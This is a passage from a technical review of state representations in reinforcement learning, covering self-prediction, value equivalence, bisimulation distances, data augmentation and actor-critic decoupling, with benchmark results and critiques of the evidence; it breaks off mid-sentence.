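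This suggests training $z$ directly on the two prediction errors, but Fujimoto and colleagues depart from the theory in three ways. They predict a vector for the next state alone, not for the next state and action together, so that the target doesn't change whenever the policy does. They compute that target with a periodically updated copy of the encoder, to avoid trivial solutions. They also put a non-linear network between $z$ and the value, because the first two changes break the exact linear relation. If the vectors satisfy the conditions of an MDP homomorphism, such a network can still represent the true values exactly. The encoder is trained only to predict rewards, next vectors and episode endings over a short sequence of steps, while the value network and the policy train separately on its output.

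The researchers tested MR.Q with the same settings on 118 environments: 5 simulated robots from the Gym benchmark, 28 control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, the same 28 tasks with image input, and 57 Atari games. MR.Q had the best average on both versions of the control suite. It came slightly behind TD7, an agent specialised for such tasks, on Gym, and behind DreamerV3, whose network has 40 times as many parameters, on Atari.

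They then changed one part of MR.Q at a time. The table gives the change in average score over five runs. A score of 1 is the return of a standard agent called TD3 on Gym, the maximum return on the control suite, and human performance on Atari.

| Change to MR.Q | Gym | Control suite | Control suite, images | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value is a plain weighted sum of $z$ | −1.17 | −0.58 | −0.41 | −1.35 |
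| No separate target encoder | −0.53 | −0.35 | −0.15 | −0.86 |
| Encoder learns only from value error | −0.56 | −0.19 | −0.07 | −0.78 |
| Non-linear prediction of reward and next vector | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.07 |

Training the encoder on predictions clearly helps, but the evidence for the linear theory is weaker. Fujimoto and colleagues take the last row as a sign that near-linearity matters more than the model's capacity, but the first row shows that the learned features are not nearly linear enough for a weighted sum to work. The theory is better seen as the source of the training losses than as a description of the trained agent.

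*Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (Acharjee and Ravindran, 2026) uses nearly the same method and reports the same pattern on 80 environments, with the best averages on the control suite and second place on Gym and Atari. Agents in these benchmarks are tested on the task they trained on, so the results show how fast and how well they learn, but not how they handle new observations.

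### Reusing the same data many times

Robots collect data slowly, so researchers often update the agent many times for each new step. With 20 updates per step instead of one, networks tend to overfit the limited data. Song, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *R2R2* that self-predictive encoders also have a problem particular to them, in which their vectors gradually use fewer independent directions.

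Their remedy adds two terms to the self-prediction loss. The first penalises any entry of the vector that hardly varies across a batch of states. The second penalises pairs of entries that carry the same information. For each pair, the agent averages the product of the two entries over the batch and squares the result, so storing the robot's position twice would produce a large penalty.

Similar methods in computer vision subtract each entry's average first. Song and colleagues don't, because of Tang and colleagues' analysis. The constant function is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1, so it is among the first things self-prediction learns, and subtracting averages removes it. A constant can't distinguish states, and Song and colleagues concede that the network could restore it through its bias terms, but they argue that this makes training harder. In an ablation on one difficult task, in which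 a simulated dog learns to trot, subtracting averages did lower the return.

Song and colleagues tested the method on 11 simulated robots, scaling scores so that each base agent gets 1.00 with one update per step. With 20 updates per step, TD7 scored 1.02 without the two extra terms and 1.24 with them. TD7 with layer normalisation scored 0.88 without them and 1.10 with them. The terms helped less on SimbaV2, a stronger agent that does not use self-prediction by default. Adding self-prediction raised its score from 1.20 to 1.34, and adding the two terms raised it to 1.38, but this last gain is well within the measurement uncertainty. Almost all of this evidence comes from agents that observe joint positions and speeds, not images, and Song and colleagues report that some instability remains at extreme rates of data reuse.

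### Models that only have to give the right values

An agent that plans with a learned model may not need the model to predict the next vector correctly. Suppose its model of the junction task wrongly predicts that A leads to R and B leads to L. Both junctions are worth 1 under the best policy, so the model still gives A and B their correct value of 0.9. Value-aware model learning trains a model to reduce the difference between the value of the next state it predicts and the value of the next state that occurred, and this difference is 0 for the mistaken model.

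Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) formalise this idea as value equivalence in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. For a policy $\pi$ and a function $v$ that assigns a number to every state, a Bellman update gives each state the expected reward under $\pi$ plus $\gamma$ times the expected $v$ at the next state. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every pair of policy and function.

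The more policies and functions the set includes, the fewer models qualify. The swapped model is equivalent for the optimal values but not for the values of a policy that always turns left, which are 1 at L and 0 at R. Under that policy, A has a value of 0.9 in the true task and 0 in the swapped model. In a task with 100 states, 4 actions and known rewards, 39,600 transition probabilities are free. Requiring equivalence for 4 independent policies and 10 independent functions leaves at most 36,000 free, and with 100 independent functions only the true model qualifies.

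The principle matters most when the model is too small to describe everything. Grimm and colleagues prove that fitting such a model to the observed transitions as closely as possible can fail to find a value-equivalent model even when one is available. The model may use its capacity to represent the lamp, as the one-bit encoder did when trained by reconstruction.

*Proper Value Equivalence*, a 2021 follow-up by Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, requires only that the model give each policy its correct value function in the long run, but individual updates need not match those of the real task. Many models meet this requirement even when it covers all policies. For example, a model may change the lamp's colour by any rule, or give a reward of 0.9 now where the real task gives 1 a step later regardless of the agent's actions. The best policy in any model that meets the requirement is still best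 in the real task, even if the requirement is checked only for policies that never act at random.

The best-known agent of this type is MuZero, which learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games by planning with its own model. MuZero encodes the current observation, steps its model through the recorded actions, and predicts the reward, the value and its own choice of action at each imagined step. Its original loss does not compare the imagined vectors with the encodings of the observations that actually followed. The 2021 paper shows that, under mild assumptions, this loss is an upper bound on the error in proper value equivalence. A change to MuZero based on this link gave a small but significant gain on Atari. A later agent, EfficientZero, adds self-prediction.

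### A loss that favours too little chance

Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, found a flaw in these losses when the model itself is random, so that it draws a next state instead of naming one. Suppose a state leads to a place worth 1 with probability 0.7 and to a place worth 0 otherwise, and the model uses probability $q$. The loss compares one draw from the model with one real outcome, and the average squared difference is

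$$q\,(1 - 0.7) + (1 - q)\,0.7 = 0.7 - 0.4\,q.$$

The expected loss is 0.42 at the true probability of 0.7, but only 0.3 at $q = 1$. Training therefore leads to a model in which the good place always follows, and the state's expected next value becomes 1 instead of 0.7, however much data there is. In general, apart from a constant, the loss equals the error that the agent should reduce plus the variance of the model's own values, so it is lower for less random models.

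The agent can draw any number of samples from its model, so it can estimate this variance and subtract it from the loss. Here the corrected loss is $q^2 - 1.4\,q + 0.7$, which is lowest at $q = 0.7$.

MuZero's loss also trains the value function, and subtracting the variance isn't enough to correct that part. Suppose a step leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 1, and the model is perfect. When the model draws the state worth 1, the real step has led to the other state half the time, so the average target is 0.5. The same is true when it draws the state worth 0, so training moves both values towards 0.5. The corrected loss guarantees only that the average value is right. Voelcker and colleagues recommend using it to train the model and using ordinary value learning to train the values.

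The flaw doesn't affect models that predict a single next state, as MuZero and most of its successors do. Voelcker and colleagues prove that such a model can give correct one-step values even in a stochastic environment, because it only has to predict a state whose value equals the average value of the possible next states. In their experiments, stochastic models still performed better in some environments.

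### Equal error, unequal planning

If a model has to be right only about what affects decisions, its total prediction error should be a poor guide to how well an agent plans with it. Wang, Fan and Huang (September 2026) tested this in *Not All Errors Matter*, using an 8-by-8 grid where an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal within 60 steps. Twelve numbers describe the situation. Six matter (the positions of the agent and key, whether the agent carries the key, and whether the door is open), and the other six describe distractors such as a colour and a wandering object.

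The researchers built 48 models from the true rules by adding random noise, some to the six relevant numbers and some to the others. The same planner used each model in 300 episodes, searching four steps ahead and scoring the outcomes with the exact optimal values.

| Noise on relevant numbers (in cells) | Noise on irrelevant numbers | Total error | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.020 | 97% |
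| 0 | 0.3 | 0.151 | 97% |
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.864 | 97% |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.059 | 85% |
| 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.152 | 37% |

Two models whose total errors differ by 1% thus succeed 97% and 37% of the time. Across these 48 models and seven trained networks, the rank correlation between total error and success was only −0.25. A correlation of −1 would mean that a larger error always goes with less success. The correlation was −0.84 for error on the relevant numbers alone.

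Part of this result follows from the planner's design, because it reads only the six relevant numbers and noise on the others can't affect it. That noise can affect a policy that takes the whole vector from an encoder. The experiment also measures how large the gap can be, and it shows that noise of up to 0.1 cells did no harm, because the planner rounds positions to the nearest cell.

The errors that matter also depend on the task. Wang and colleagues changed the rules so that the colour determines which of two goals gives a reward and which is a hazard. They compared a model that is wrong about the colour with one that is wrong about a second, irrelevant switch. Both models had succeeded 97% of the time in the original task. In the new task, the success rate fell to 82% for the model that was wrong about the colour and stayed at 97% for the other, even though the other model's total error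 was slightly larger.

Neither measure of error reliably ranked the seven trained networks. One network trained on random play never succeeded because it had rarely seen the agent pick up the key. It predicted "carrying" at 0.19, but the door needs 0.5, and this error was too rare to show up in any average. Another network, trained to predict only the six relevant numbers, had the lowest relevant error, 0.011, but succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 75% for a network trained equally on all twelve. The planner feeds a network's predictions back into it, so the six numbers this network had never learned to predict soon gave it inputs outside its training data.

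Wang and colleagues also tried to estimate from data which numbers matter, by training a value network and measuring how much its output changed with each number. The estimate put about 40% of the weight on the six distractors, and error weighted this way predicted success no better than total error did.

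## Tests with distracting backgrounds and sensor noise

Encoders trained on behavioural distances should help most when much of the observation is irrelevant to the task. Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2020, when they introduced DBC. They ran each agent on nine simulated robot tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with 10 random seeds. The robots moved in front of a plain background, coloured circles that drifted like gas molecules, or natural video.

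SLAC, which learns a model of its environment by reconstructing images, was generally the best agent on the plain background. With the circles, DBC's returns held steady while those of the other agents began to fall, and with natural video DBC did substantially better than the rest. Two of the other agents were copies of DBC that replaced the distance loss with reconstruction or with a contrastive loss, which trains an encoder to pick out the true future observation among others. The results are therefore good evidence that the distance loss worked better than those two losses on busy backgrounds. They are weaker evidence about simpler agents, because the comparison left out plain SAC, the algorithm DBC is built on.

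The second experiment did include SAC, and was set on a highway in the driving simulator CARLA. The car shared the road with 20 other vehicles and had five roof cameras with a combined view of 300 degrees. The reward increased with progress along the road and decreased with collisions and steering. Zhang and colleagues trained each agent for 100,000 steps with 3 seeds. The results below are averages over 100 episodes.

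| | SAC | DeepMDP | DBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes that reached 100 m | 12% | 17% | 24% |
| Average distance | 123 m | 107 m | 179 m |
| Crash intensity | 4,604 | 1,958 | 2,673 |

DBC drove furthest, but DeepMDP's crashes were milder. If each share comes from 100 episodes, the difference between 24% and 17% has a standard error of about 6 points and could easily be due to chance. SAC drove further on average than DeepMDP, even though it has no additional loss for its encoder.

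In *Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control*, Tomar, Mishra and colleagues (2021) compared methods on Atari games and on six image-based control tasks with distractors to find out which parts of such methods matter. According to Luo and colleagues, a simple agent whose encoder learned to predict the reward and its own next vector outperformed DBC. DBC's released code also trains its encoder on both predictions, so DBC's success in 2020 may be due more to these predictions than to the distance loss.

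### Seven agents and 370 settings

Luo and colleagues ran a much larger comparison of seven agents in 2025. DBC, DBC with a norm limit, MICo, RAP and SimSR have a distance loss, while SAC and DeepMDP do not. All seven learn the policy with SAC and differ in how they train the encoder. Each trained for about 2 million steps, with 12 seeds on tasks that use robot sensor readings and 5 on tasks that use camera images. Returns range from 0 to 1,000.

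| Tasks | Noise | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| 20 with sensors | Random numbers alongside the readings | 200 |
| 6 with sensors | Random numbers mixed into the readings | 30 |
| 14 with a camera, same kind of background in training and test | Plain, still image (grey or colour), video (grey or colour), random pixels | 84 |
| 14 with a camera, new backgrounds in the test | Still image or video, grey or colour | 56 |

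In the first group, the agent receives between 2 and 128 extra numbers, redrawn at every step, with a standard deviation between 0.2 and 8. One of these noise settings belongs to two series, so the count of 200 includes it twice. In the camera tasks, the background covers between 93% and 99.7% of the pixels.

### The denoising factor

A high return doesn't show that the encoder has removed the noise, since the policy may have learned to disregard it. Luo and colleagues therefore measure the encoder directly. For each observation $x$ that the agent meets, they draw positive examples $x_+$, which show the same task-relevant state with different noise, and negative examples $x_-$, which are other observations from the same policy. Pos is the average distance between $\phi(x)$ and $\phi(x_+)$, and Neg is the average distance between $\phi(x)$ and $\phi(x_-)$. The denoising factor is

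$$\mathrm{DF} = \frac{\mathrm{Neg} - \mathrm{Pos}}{\mathrm{Neg} + \mathrm{Pos}}.$$

The score lies between −1 and 1. The oracle encoder scores 1 because noise never changes its output. An encoder scores 0 if changing the noise moves its output vector as far, on average, as switching to another random observation.

The earlier encoder for the junction task outputs two numbers. The first is $-1$ at L and $+1$ at R, and the second is 0 for red and 1 for blue. If the agent is equally often at L and R, under either lamp, a positive example has the other colour half the time, so Pos is 0.5. The distance to a negative example is 0, 1, 2 or $\sqrt 5$ with equal probability, so Neg is 1.31 and the denoising factor is 0.45. If the second number were 5 for blue instead of 1, Pos would be 2.5, Neg would be 3.10, and the factor would fall to 0.11.

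A high denoising factor shows that the encoder has removed the noise, but not that it has kept everything the task needs. An encoder that gives A and B one vector and L and R another has a Pos of 0 and a positive Neg, so it scores a perfect 1, yet the agent can't tell which way to turn. The score is therefore informative only alongside the return. Computing it also requires a simulator that can show the same state again with different noise.

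### Distance losses against simple agents

The table averages the per-task returns that Luo and colleagues report. Sensor noise is 32 extra random numbers, with a standard deviation of 0.2 when weak and 8 when strong. In the last column, the background is a colour photograph that stays the same in training and test.

| Agent | Sensors, weak noise | Sensors, strong noise | Camera, plain background | Camera, colour photograph |
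|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimSR | 834 | 843 | 675 | 625 |
| DBC with norm limit | 658 | 642 | 692 | 543 |
| MICo | 618 | 552 | 707 | 675 |
| DeepMDP | 664 | 506 | 699 | 623 |
| SAC | 683 | 502 | 675 | 597 |
| RAP | 572 | 469 | 801 | 706 |
| DBC | 429 | 304 | 513 | 444 |

DBC came last in every column, although later papers commonly use it as the baseline for distance learning. SAC and DeepMDP were competitive in most settings. SimSR clearly led on the sensor tasks, in both return and denoising factor, but ranked far below the best methods on the camera tasks. RAP showed the reverse pattern. The averages for the camera tasks are rough, because results on a single task can vary widely with five seeds. For example, SAC's 95% interval for catching a ball in a cup on a plain background is 795 ± 468.

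RAP's lead with a camera is also weak evidence for metric learning. Luo and colleagues kept the settings in its published code, which give the angle between vectors a weight of one millionth in the distance. They note that this almost disables metric learning. RAP also had a lower learning rate and longer vectors than most of the other agents, which may explain part of its lead.

Grey video backgrounds, the usual test in earlier work on learned distances, were barely harder than plain backgrounds for the simple agents. On the seven easiest camera tasks, SAC averaged 900 with a plain background and 911 with grey video, while DeepMDP averaged 919 and 906. DBC fell from 736 to 506, and it earned no reward on a task that involves spinning an object with a finger.

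Among the camera settings with the same kind of noise in training and test, the hardest was a background of random pixels, redrawn at every step. This is surprising because self-prediction theory suggests that an encoder should easily drop such noise, since the noise doesn't help predict anything. The robot may be hard to find because it fills at most 7% of the image, but Luo and colleagues leave the explanation to later work. They point out that Zhang, Wu and Pineau (2018), in *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning*, found natural video harder than random pixels on Atari games.

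### What layer normalisation changes

The camera encoders in this study apply layer normalisation to their output, but most of the sensor encoders do not. Luo and colleagues added it to the sensor encoders on six tasks, from easy to hard, under the strongest noise. The averages over the six tasks are:

| Agent | Without layer normalisation | With layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMDP | 364 | 790 |
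| SimSR | 776 | 772 |
| DBC with norm limit | 520 | 570 |
| SAC | 435 | 546 |
| MICo | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | 399 | 491 |
| DBC | 226 | 312 |

DeepMDP gained most, with its return rising from 348 to 776 on a task in which a two-legged robot runs and from 168 to 926 on the harder of two tasks that require turning an object with a finger. With this one change, an agent without a distance loss matched SimSR. SimSR gained nothing, probably because it already scales every vector to length 1. SAC's return on the running task, however, fell from 635 to 535.

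SimSR's other advantage is self-prediction, which it needs for its model of the next vector. To separate the effect of self-prediction from that of the distance loss, Luo and colleagues used a version of SimSR that takes the next states from recorded data, so that the distance loss no longer depends on the model. When they then stopped self-prediction from training the encoder, performance on the noisy sensor tasks dropped markedly. Self-prediction and normalisation together thus explain SimSR's results at least as well as its distance does.

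Using a slowly updated target encoder and making the distance loss less sensitive to large errors brought only a modest further improvement to DBC with a norm limit.

When the noise was mixed into the readings, all seven agents got much worse as the noise grew, even with layer normalisation. DeepMDP and SimSR held up relatively well. In this setting, each number the agent receives is a weighted sum of all the true readings and all the noise. For example, the agent might receive $s + \xi$ and $s - \xi$ instead of the reading $s$ and the noise $\xi$. It can then no longer ignore one input and has to learn that adding the two cancels the noise.

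### The distance loss by itself

The agents in these comparisons train their encoders on several losses at once, and each agent collects its own data. To isolate the effect of the distance loss, Luo and colleagues had one SAC agent with layer normalisation collect the data and trained a separate encoder on it. This encoder does not affect the agent's actions, so encoders trained on different losses learn from the same kind of data and their denoising factors are comparable.

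On the six sensor tasks, distance losses alone removed some noise, but less than self-prediction alone. Adding reward prediction to self-prediction helped only a little. Layer normalisation raised the denoising factor substantially for encoders trained on self-prediction, but only modestly for those trained on distances. Adding a distance loss to self-prediction generally brought no further improvement.

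MICo's denoising factor stayed low throughout, which fits its positive self-distances.

The exact bisimulation metric ignores exogenous noise, but these agents' approximations of it removed the noise no better than a simpler loss did. The extra loss also slows each update. With camera images, an update took 2.03 times as long as SAC's for DBC, 2.20 times for RAP and 1.44 times for DeepMDP.

### Backgrounds the agent has not seen

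For the tests with new backgrounds, Luo and colleagues took video clips of people driving cars from a public dataset, using 817 for training and 90 for testing. The test clips therefore resembled the training clips in subject.

Still images were the hard case, and all seven agents struggled when the test replaced the photograph they had trained with. The photograph did no harm when the test used it too. An agent trained on video sees at least 1,000 different frames, whereas an agent trained on a still image sees only one. As with the encoder that Zelezetsky and colleagues trained on a single look, its training does not teach it to ignore a new background.

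Generalising to new video clips was easier. With grey video, even SAC performed almost as well on new clips as on familiar ones, and Luo and colleagues question whether agents need a distance loss at all for this common test. The drop was considerably larger with colour video. SAC and DeepMDP remained competitive here too.

### Why earlier results looked better

Earlier papers on distance learning mostly trained and tested with grey video backgrounds. If plain SAC does almost as well with these backgrounds as without them, a good return there is weak evidence that a method removes noise. These papers also reported returns but did not measure the encoder, apart from showing 2D projections of its vectors. Their agents combined the distance loss with self-prediction, reward prediction or normalisation, so a gain over a baseline without these parts could have come from any of them.

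The choice of baselines also mattered. DBC was the weakest agent in Luo and colleagues' study, so a new distance method can beat it more easily than it can beat SAC or DeepMDP, which researchers often left out.

Luo and colleagues simplified two of the methods they compared to focus on the distance loss. They removed the intrinsic reward and inverse dynamics from the version of DBC with a norm limit, and replaced SimSR's group of models with a single one, so their results give little evidence about the full published versions. They also reused hyperparameters that earlier researchers had tuned for camera tasks with plain or grey backgrounds, even on sensor tasks, where some methods might do better with other settings.

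All the tasks are continuous control, mostly of walking or swinging robots, and all the agents build on SAC. The study does not test games with a few discrete actions, other kinds of robot, other base algorithms, or noise that interacts with the task, such as an object that covers the robot. It also includes no agent built around data augmentation, which may be the strongest rival explanation of robustness.

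### Distances without rewards on pretrained features

Later work has tried bisimulation in models used for planning. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) is a model trained by self-prediction. One such model, DINO-WM, represents images as vectors from DINOv2, an image encoder pretrained on a very large image collection. DINO-WM learns only how actions change these vectors. An agent can then reach a goal shown in an image by searching for actions that bring the predicted vector close to the goal's vector.

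In *JEPA-Bisim*, Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026) found that DINO-WM is sensitive to backgrounds. Their method keeps DINOv2 fixed and adds a small encoder that shortens the vector for each image patch from 384 numbers to 32. It trains this encoder on self-prediction and a distance loss. The distance loss uses no rewards and moves the distance between two vectors towards $\gamma$ times the distance between their predicted next vectors.

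They tested it on steering a point through a maze and pushing a T-shaped block into place, with 50 pairs of start and goal for each condition. At test time, they introduced changes such as new colours, colour gradients and moving dots. In the maze, they also compared it with domain randomisation, which here means varying the background in 40% of the training data.

| Maze task | Success, original background | Average relative loss over five changes | Success, large colour gradient |
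|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 80% | 21.5% | 48% |
| DINO-WM with domain randomisation | 82% | 7.8% | 64% |
| With the bisimulation encoder | 78% | −3.1% (a gain) | 78% |

Domain randomisation fully protected the model against mild changes and failed mainly on backgrounds more extreme than those in its training data. The bisimulation encoder stayed robust to all of them. With 50 episodes, a difference of a few percentage points could easily be due to chance, but the drop from 80% to 48% is unlikely to be.

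The new model's advantage in block pushing is smaller in absolute terms than the relative losses suggest. After training on only 1,000 samples, it succeeded in 36% of episodes with the original backgrounds, compared with 48% for DINO-WM. Changing the backgrounds reduced its success rate by an average of 7.8% in relative terms and DINO-WM's by 47.6%, leaving them at about 33% and 25%.

It is also unclear how much of the robustness comes from bisimulation. Without rewards, the correct distance between any two states is 0, so the distance loss alone would collapse the encoder. Toso and colleagues prevent this with a second loss that keeps the vectors varied. They noticed that the direction in which pretrained features vary most mainly reflects the background, so they designed this loss to protect variation in the other directions. This gives the encoder a way to discard the background that is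 separate from bisimulation. They write that without it, the bisimulation encoder would remove irrelevant variation only partially.

The pretrained features matter too. When Toso and colleagues trained the image encoder from scratch, the model's success rate in the maze fell by 29.4% on average, a larger drop than DINO-WM's. With two other pretrained encoders, the drops were 3.0% and 0.0%.

### Data augmentation

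Data augmentation randomly alters training images and leaves the recorded action and reward unchanged. An agent that trains on images of a robot with many artificial backgrounds may learn to ignore backgrounds without any measure of how states behave. In terms of the denoising factor, augmentation creates positive examples. An agent trained with a distance loss has to infer from rewards and transitions that two images show the same state. If all the training images have the same background, no pair differs only in the background.

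Augmentation also works on clean images. Luo and colleagues report that Li, Shang and colleagues (2022), in *Does Self-Supervised Learning Really Improve Reinforcement Learning from Pixels?*, found that a loss similar to self-prediction helped agents on six control tasks and Atari games, but less than augmentation did.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, combine augmentation with an encoder that splits its output in two. In their method, T2RD, a "content" vector is meant to hold what the task needs and a "style" vector the rest, and only the content vector reaches the policy. For each training image, the agent makes an altered copy and then trains on three losses:

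1. The content vectors of the image and its altered copy should be the same.
2. The altered copy's content vector and the original's style vector should together suffice to reconstruct the original's full encoding. If the content vector still carried traces of the new background, they would conflict with the original style.
3. The altered copy's content vector and the action should predict the content vector of the next original image.

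Wang and colleagues trained agents for 500,000 steps on one fixed background, then tested them on five control tasks with new colours, easy video and hard video, using five seeds. T2RD had the highest return in 9 of the 15 combinations of task and test condition. With hard video, it scored 725 on swinging up a pole on a cart, compared with 544 for the next best agent, but only 444 on walking, compared with 739 for an agent that learns which pixels affect its values. In two robot-arm tasks, T2RD did best in 7 of 8 altered environments.

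T2RD has no behavioural distance loss, and none of the nine methods it was compared with in the control tasks used a behavioural distance, so these results can't show whether such a loss would help. Wang and colleagues derive a bound on T2RD's value error by assuming that distances between content vectors approximate the bisimulation metric, but none of its three losses directly enforces this.

Their experiments allow a comparison between the method and its augmentation. T2RD randomly alters each batch of images with either random overlay, which blends the image with an unrelated photograph, or random convolution, which changes colours and textures while preserving shapes. SVEA is an older agent that uses augmented images to train its value estimates, but not to compute the targets for them. The table shows returns with hard video backgrounds.

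| Task and agent | Overlay only | Overlay and convolution |
|---|---|---|
| Finger spin, SVEA | 335 | 650 |
| Finger spin, T2RD | 464 | 833 |
| Cartpole swing-up, SVEA | 393 | 592 |
| Cartpole swing-up, T2RD | 519 | 725 |

On both tasks, adding the second augmentation raised the return by 199 to 369, more than the 126 to 183 gained by switching from SVEA to T2RD. But on the finger task, the second augmentation lowered the return from 822 to 746 for the agent that learns which pixels affect its values.

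SVEA and another older agent, SODA, generally did better with random convolution augmentation when the test changed colours, and with random overlay when it added video. On the finger task with easy video, SODA's return was 363 with convolution and 695 with overlay. T2RD scored 833 on the hard video version of that task when it chose the two augmentations equally often, but 459 when it used overlay only 10% of the time.

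These agents became robust to changes that resembled their training images, as Toso and colleagues' model with domain randomisation did. A similar explanation fits Luo and colleagues' agents, which coped with new backgrounds after training on video but not after training on one photograph. Variety in the training images explains a good deal of the robustness in all three studies, more than the form of the representation loss does.

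A weakness of augmentation is that the designer has to know in advance what is irrelevant. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their split between content and style may fail when the task depends on appearance, as when a robot navigates by the texture of the ground. Random convolution also changes the colours of traffic lights as well as buildings, so a driving agent trained to encode the original and altered images identically could no longer tell red from green.

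## Unseen levels: features that predict value can mislead the policy

Unlike a background change, a new Procgen level also changes the task's layout, and a representation that predicts value well can then be a poor basis for choosing actions. Raileanu and Fergus (2021) made this argument about agents such as PPO in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. PPO trains a policy network, called the actor, and a critic, which predicts the value of each observation as a baseline for judging whether an action turned out better than expected. When PPO learns from images, the two usually share one encoder.

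### Same view, same action, different value

In Ninja, a Procgen game, the agent runs to the right until it reaches a goal worth 10. Raileanu and Fergus show two levels that open with the same arrangement of platform and bombs but different backgrounds. Moving right is correct in both. A PPO agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50, so with the paper's discount factor of 0.999, the opening view is worth about 9.76 in the short level and 9.51 in the long one.

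The agent sees only part of the level, and the visible platform and bombs don't reveal the level's length. The critic can still fit the training values by memorising that a black background means 9.76 and a blue one means 9.51. This doesn't help in a new level, where a black background can come with any length. If the actor and critic share an encoder, the vector that the actor uses also contains the background colour. As with the encoder that kept the lamp's colour, this may cause no mistakes until the background is new.

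Raileanu and Fergus support this with the critic's predictions over one Ninja level. An agent trained on 200 levels predicted values that rose almost in a straight line towards the goal, which is possible only if it had information about how many steps remained. The predictions of an agent trained on 10,000 levels did not follow such a line, and that agent generalised better. They also trained PPO on six numbers of levels between 200 and 10,000, and both the test score and the critic's error rose with the number of levels. This fits the argument but is weak evidence for it, because more levels would make values harder to memorise and improve the test score even if neither affected the other.

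Sharing an encoder may not be the only cause of memorisation. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (Lyle, 2022) traces it to the unstructured targets an agent must predict early in training, and proposes distillation, in which a network learns to copy an already trained agent.

### Separate networks and a different prediction

The simplest remedy is to give the actor and the critic separate networks. According to Raileanu and Fergus, earlier attempts had learned badly even on the training levels, because the policy's own training signal is sparse and noisy and the actor's encoder depends on the value error to learn useful features. Their agent, DAAC, therefore has a separate critic and trains the actor's network to predict the advantage as well,

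$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

which is how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state.

The Ninja levels show why predicting advantages might help. An action that wastes one step loses 0.1% of the value, so its advantage under the best policy is −0.0098 in the short level and −0.0095 in the long one. A network that predicted the average across the two levels would be off by 0.13 on each value but by only about 0.0001 on each advantage, which is small next to the 0.01 difference between a good action and a wasted step. Raileanu and Fergus acknowledge that they have no firm theoretical argument for predicting advantages.

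A second version, IDAAC, also trains the actor's encoder to leave out how far the episode has run. A small network called a discriminator receives the actor's vectors for two observations from one episode and learns to predict which came earlier, while the encoder learns to keep the discriminator's output at one half. If the encoder fully succeeds, its vectors can't encode the number of remaining steps. In a task that requires one action early and another late, this would also remove information the agent needs. Raileanu and Fergus expect the added loss to help mainly when the agent has a partial view, a goal to reach and levels of varying length, and they give it a weight of only 0.001 in the training objective.

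The table shows the Procgen results as percentages of PPO's score, averaged over 16 games and 10 runs. UCB-DrAC relies on data augmentation. PPG also separates the networks, but periodically trains the actor's network to predict values.

| Agent | 200 training levels | Unseen levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 |
| UCB-DrAC | 119 | 140 |
| PPG | 145 | 152 |
| DAAC | 131 | 162 |
| IDAAC | 132 | 164 |

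In 2021 these were the best published results on unseen levels. PPG did better than DAAC in training and worse on unseen levels, as expected from the argument. The gain from hiding the episode's progress is well within the variation between runs. Five-run ablations support the two main parts of DAAC. Test scores fell when the actor's network predicted values instead of advantages, and when one shared network predicted both.

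Two games account for much of IDAAC's average improvement over PPO. IDAAC scored 23.3 against PPO's 5.2 on Plunder and 18.5 against 3.7 on BigFish. In the other 14 games, its test score was about a third higher than PPO's on average, with almost no difference on Maze and CaveFlyer.

Percentages of PPO's score also don't show how well PPO performed. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) found that an agent choosing actions at random earned 3.15 on unseen levels of Heist. Raileanu and Fergus report 2.5 for PPO and 3.5 for IDAAC, so IDAAC's 40% improvement over PPO brings it roughly to the level of random play. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different test levels.

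Keshari also found that the score depends on how the agent chooses actions from its policy. In Miner, PPO agents scored 5.93 on unseen levels when they sampled actions from the policy, but 0.60 when they always took the most probable action. A random agent scored 1.17. Of the twelve Procgen codebases Keshari audited, nine, including DAAC's, sample actions at test time without an explicit choice in the evaluation code. This makes a generalisation gap hard to interpret unless researchers report how actions were chosen and what a random agent scored, though it doesn't invalidate the comparison between DAAC and PPO.

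### Measuring what the actor and the critic encode

In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) trained PPO, PPG and DCPG (a close variant of PPG) on Procgen, each with a shared encoder and with separate encoders for the actor and critic. At the end of training, they collected 4,096 steps of play on the training levels and estimated the mutual information between the encoders' output vectors and four other quantities. Mutual information, $I(X;Y)$, is how much knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$, and is 0 if the two are independent.

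In the table, $Z$ is the vector at one step, $Z'$ the vector at the next, $L$ the level, $V$ the discounted return from that step on, and $A$ the action. The last two columns show how PPO's encoders differ from a shared one.

| Measure | What a high value makes possible | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| $I(Z;L)$ | Identifying the training level | −20% | +35% |
| $I(Z;V)$ | Predicting the return | +37% | +41% |
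| $I((Z,Z');A)$ | Telling which action led from one vector to the next | +23% | −48% |
| $I(Z;Z')$ | Telling consecutive vectors from unrelated ones | −96% | +324% |

The critic's encoder specialises in the level, the return and how one situation follows another, while the actor's specialises in actions. Garcin and colleagues explain the split with an inspector on an assembly line who accepts or rejects parts, where accepting a defective part ends the episode. If each correct decision earns 1 point, without discounting, the best policy's value is the number of parts left. The smallest useful encoder for the actor has two codes, "accept" and "reject". The smallest one for the critic has a code for each number of parts left, so it doesn't distinguish good parts from defective ones. An agent that acted on the critic's code could do no better than reject every part, because accepting a defective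 one would end the episode.

They also state a bound that links the first measure to generalisation. If every value lies between $-D/2$ and $D/2$ and the agent trains on $n$ levels, then

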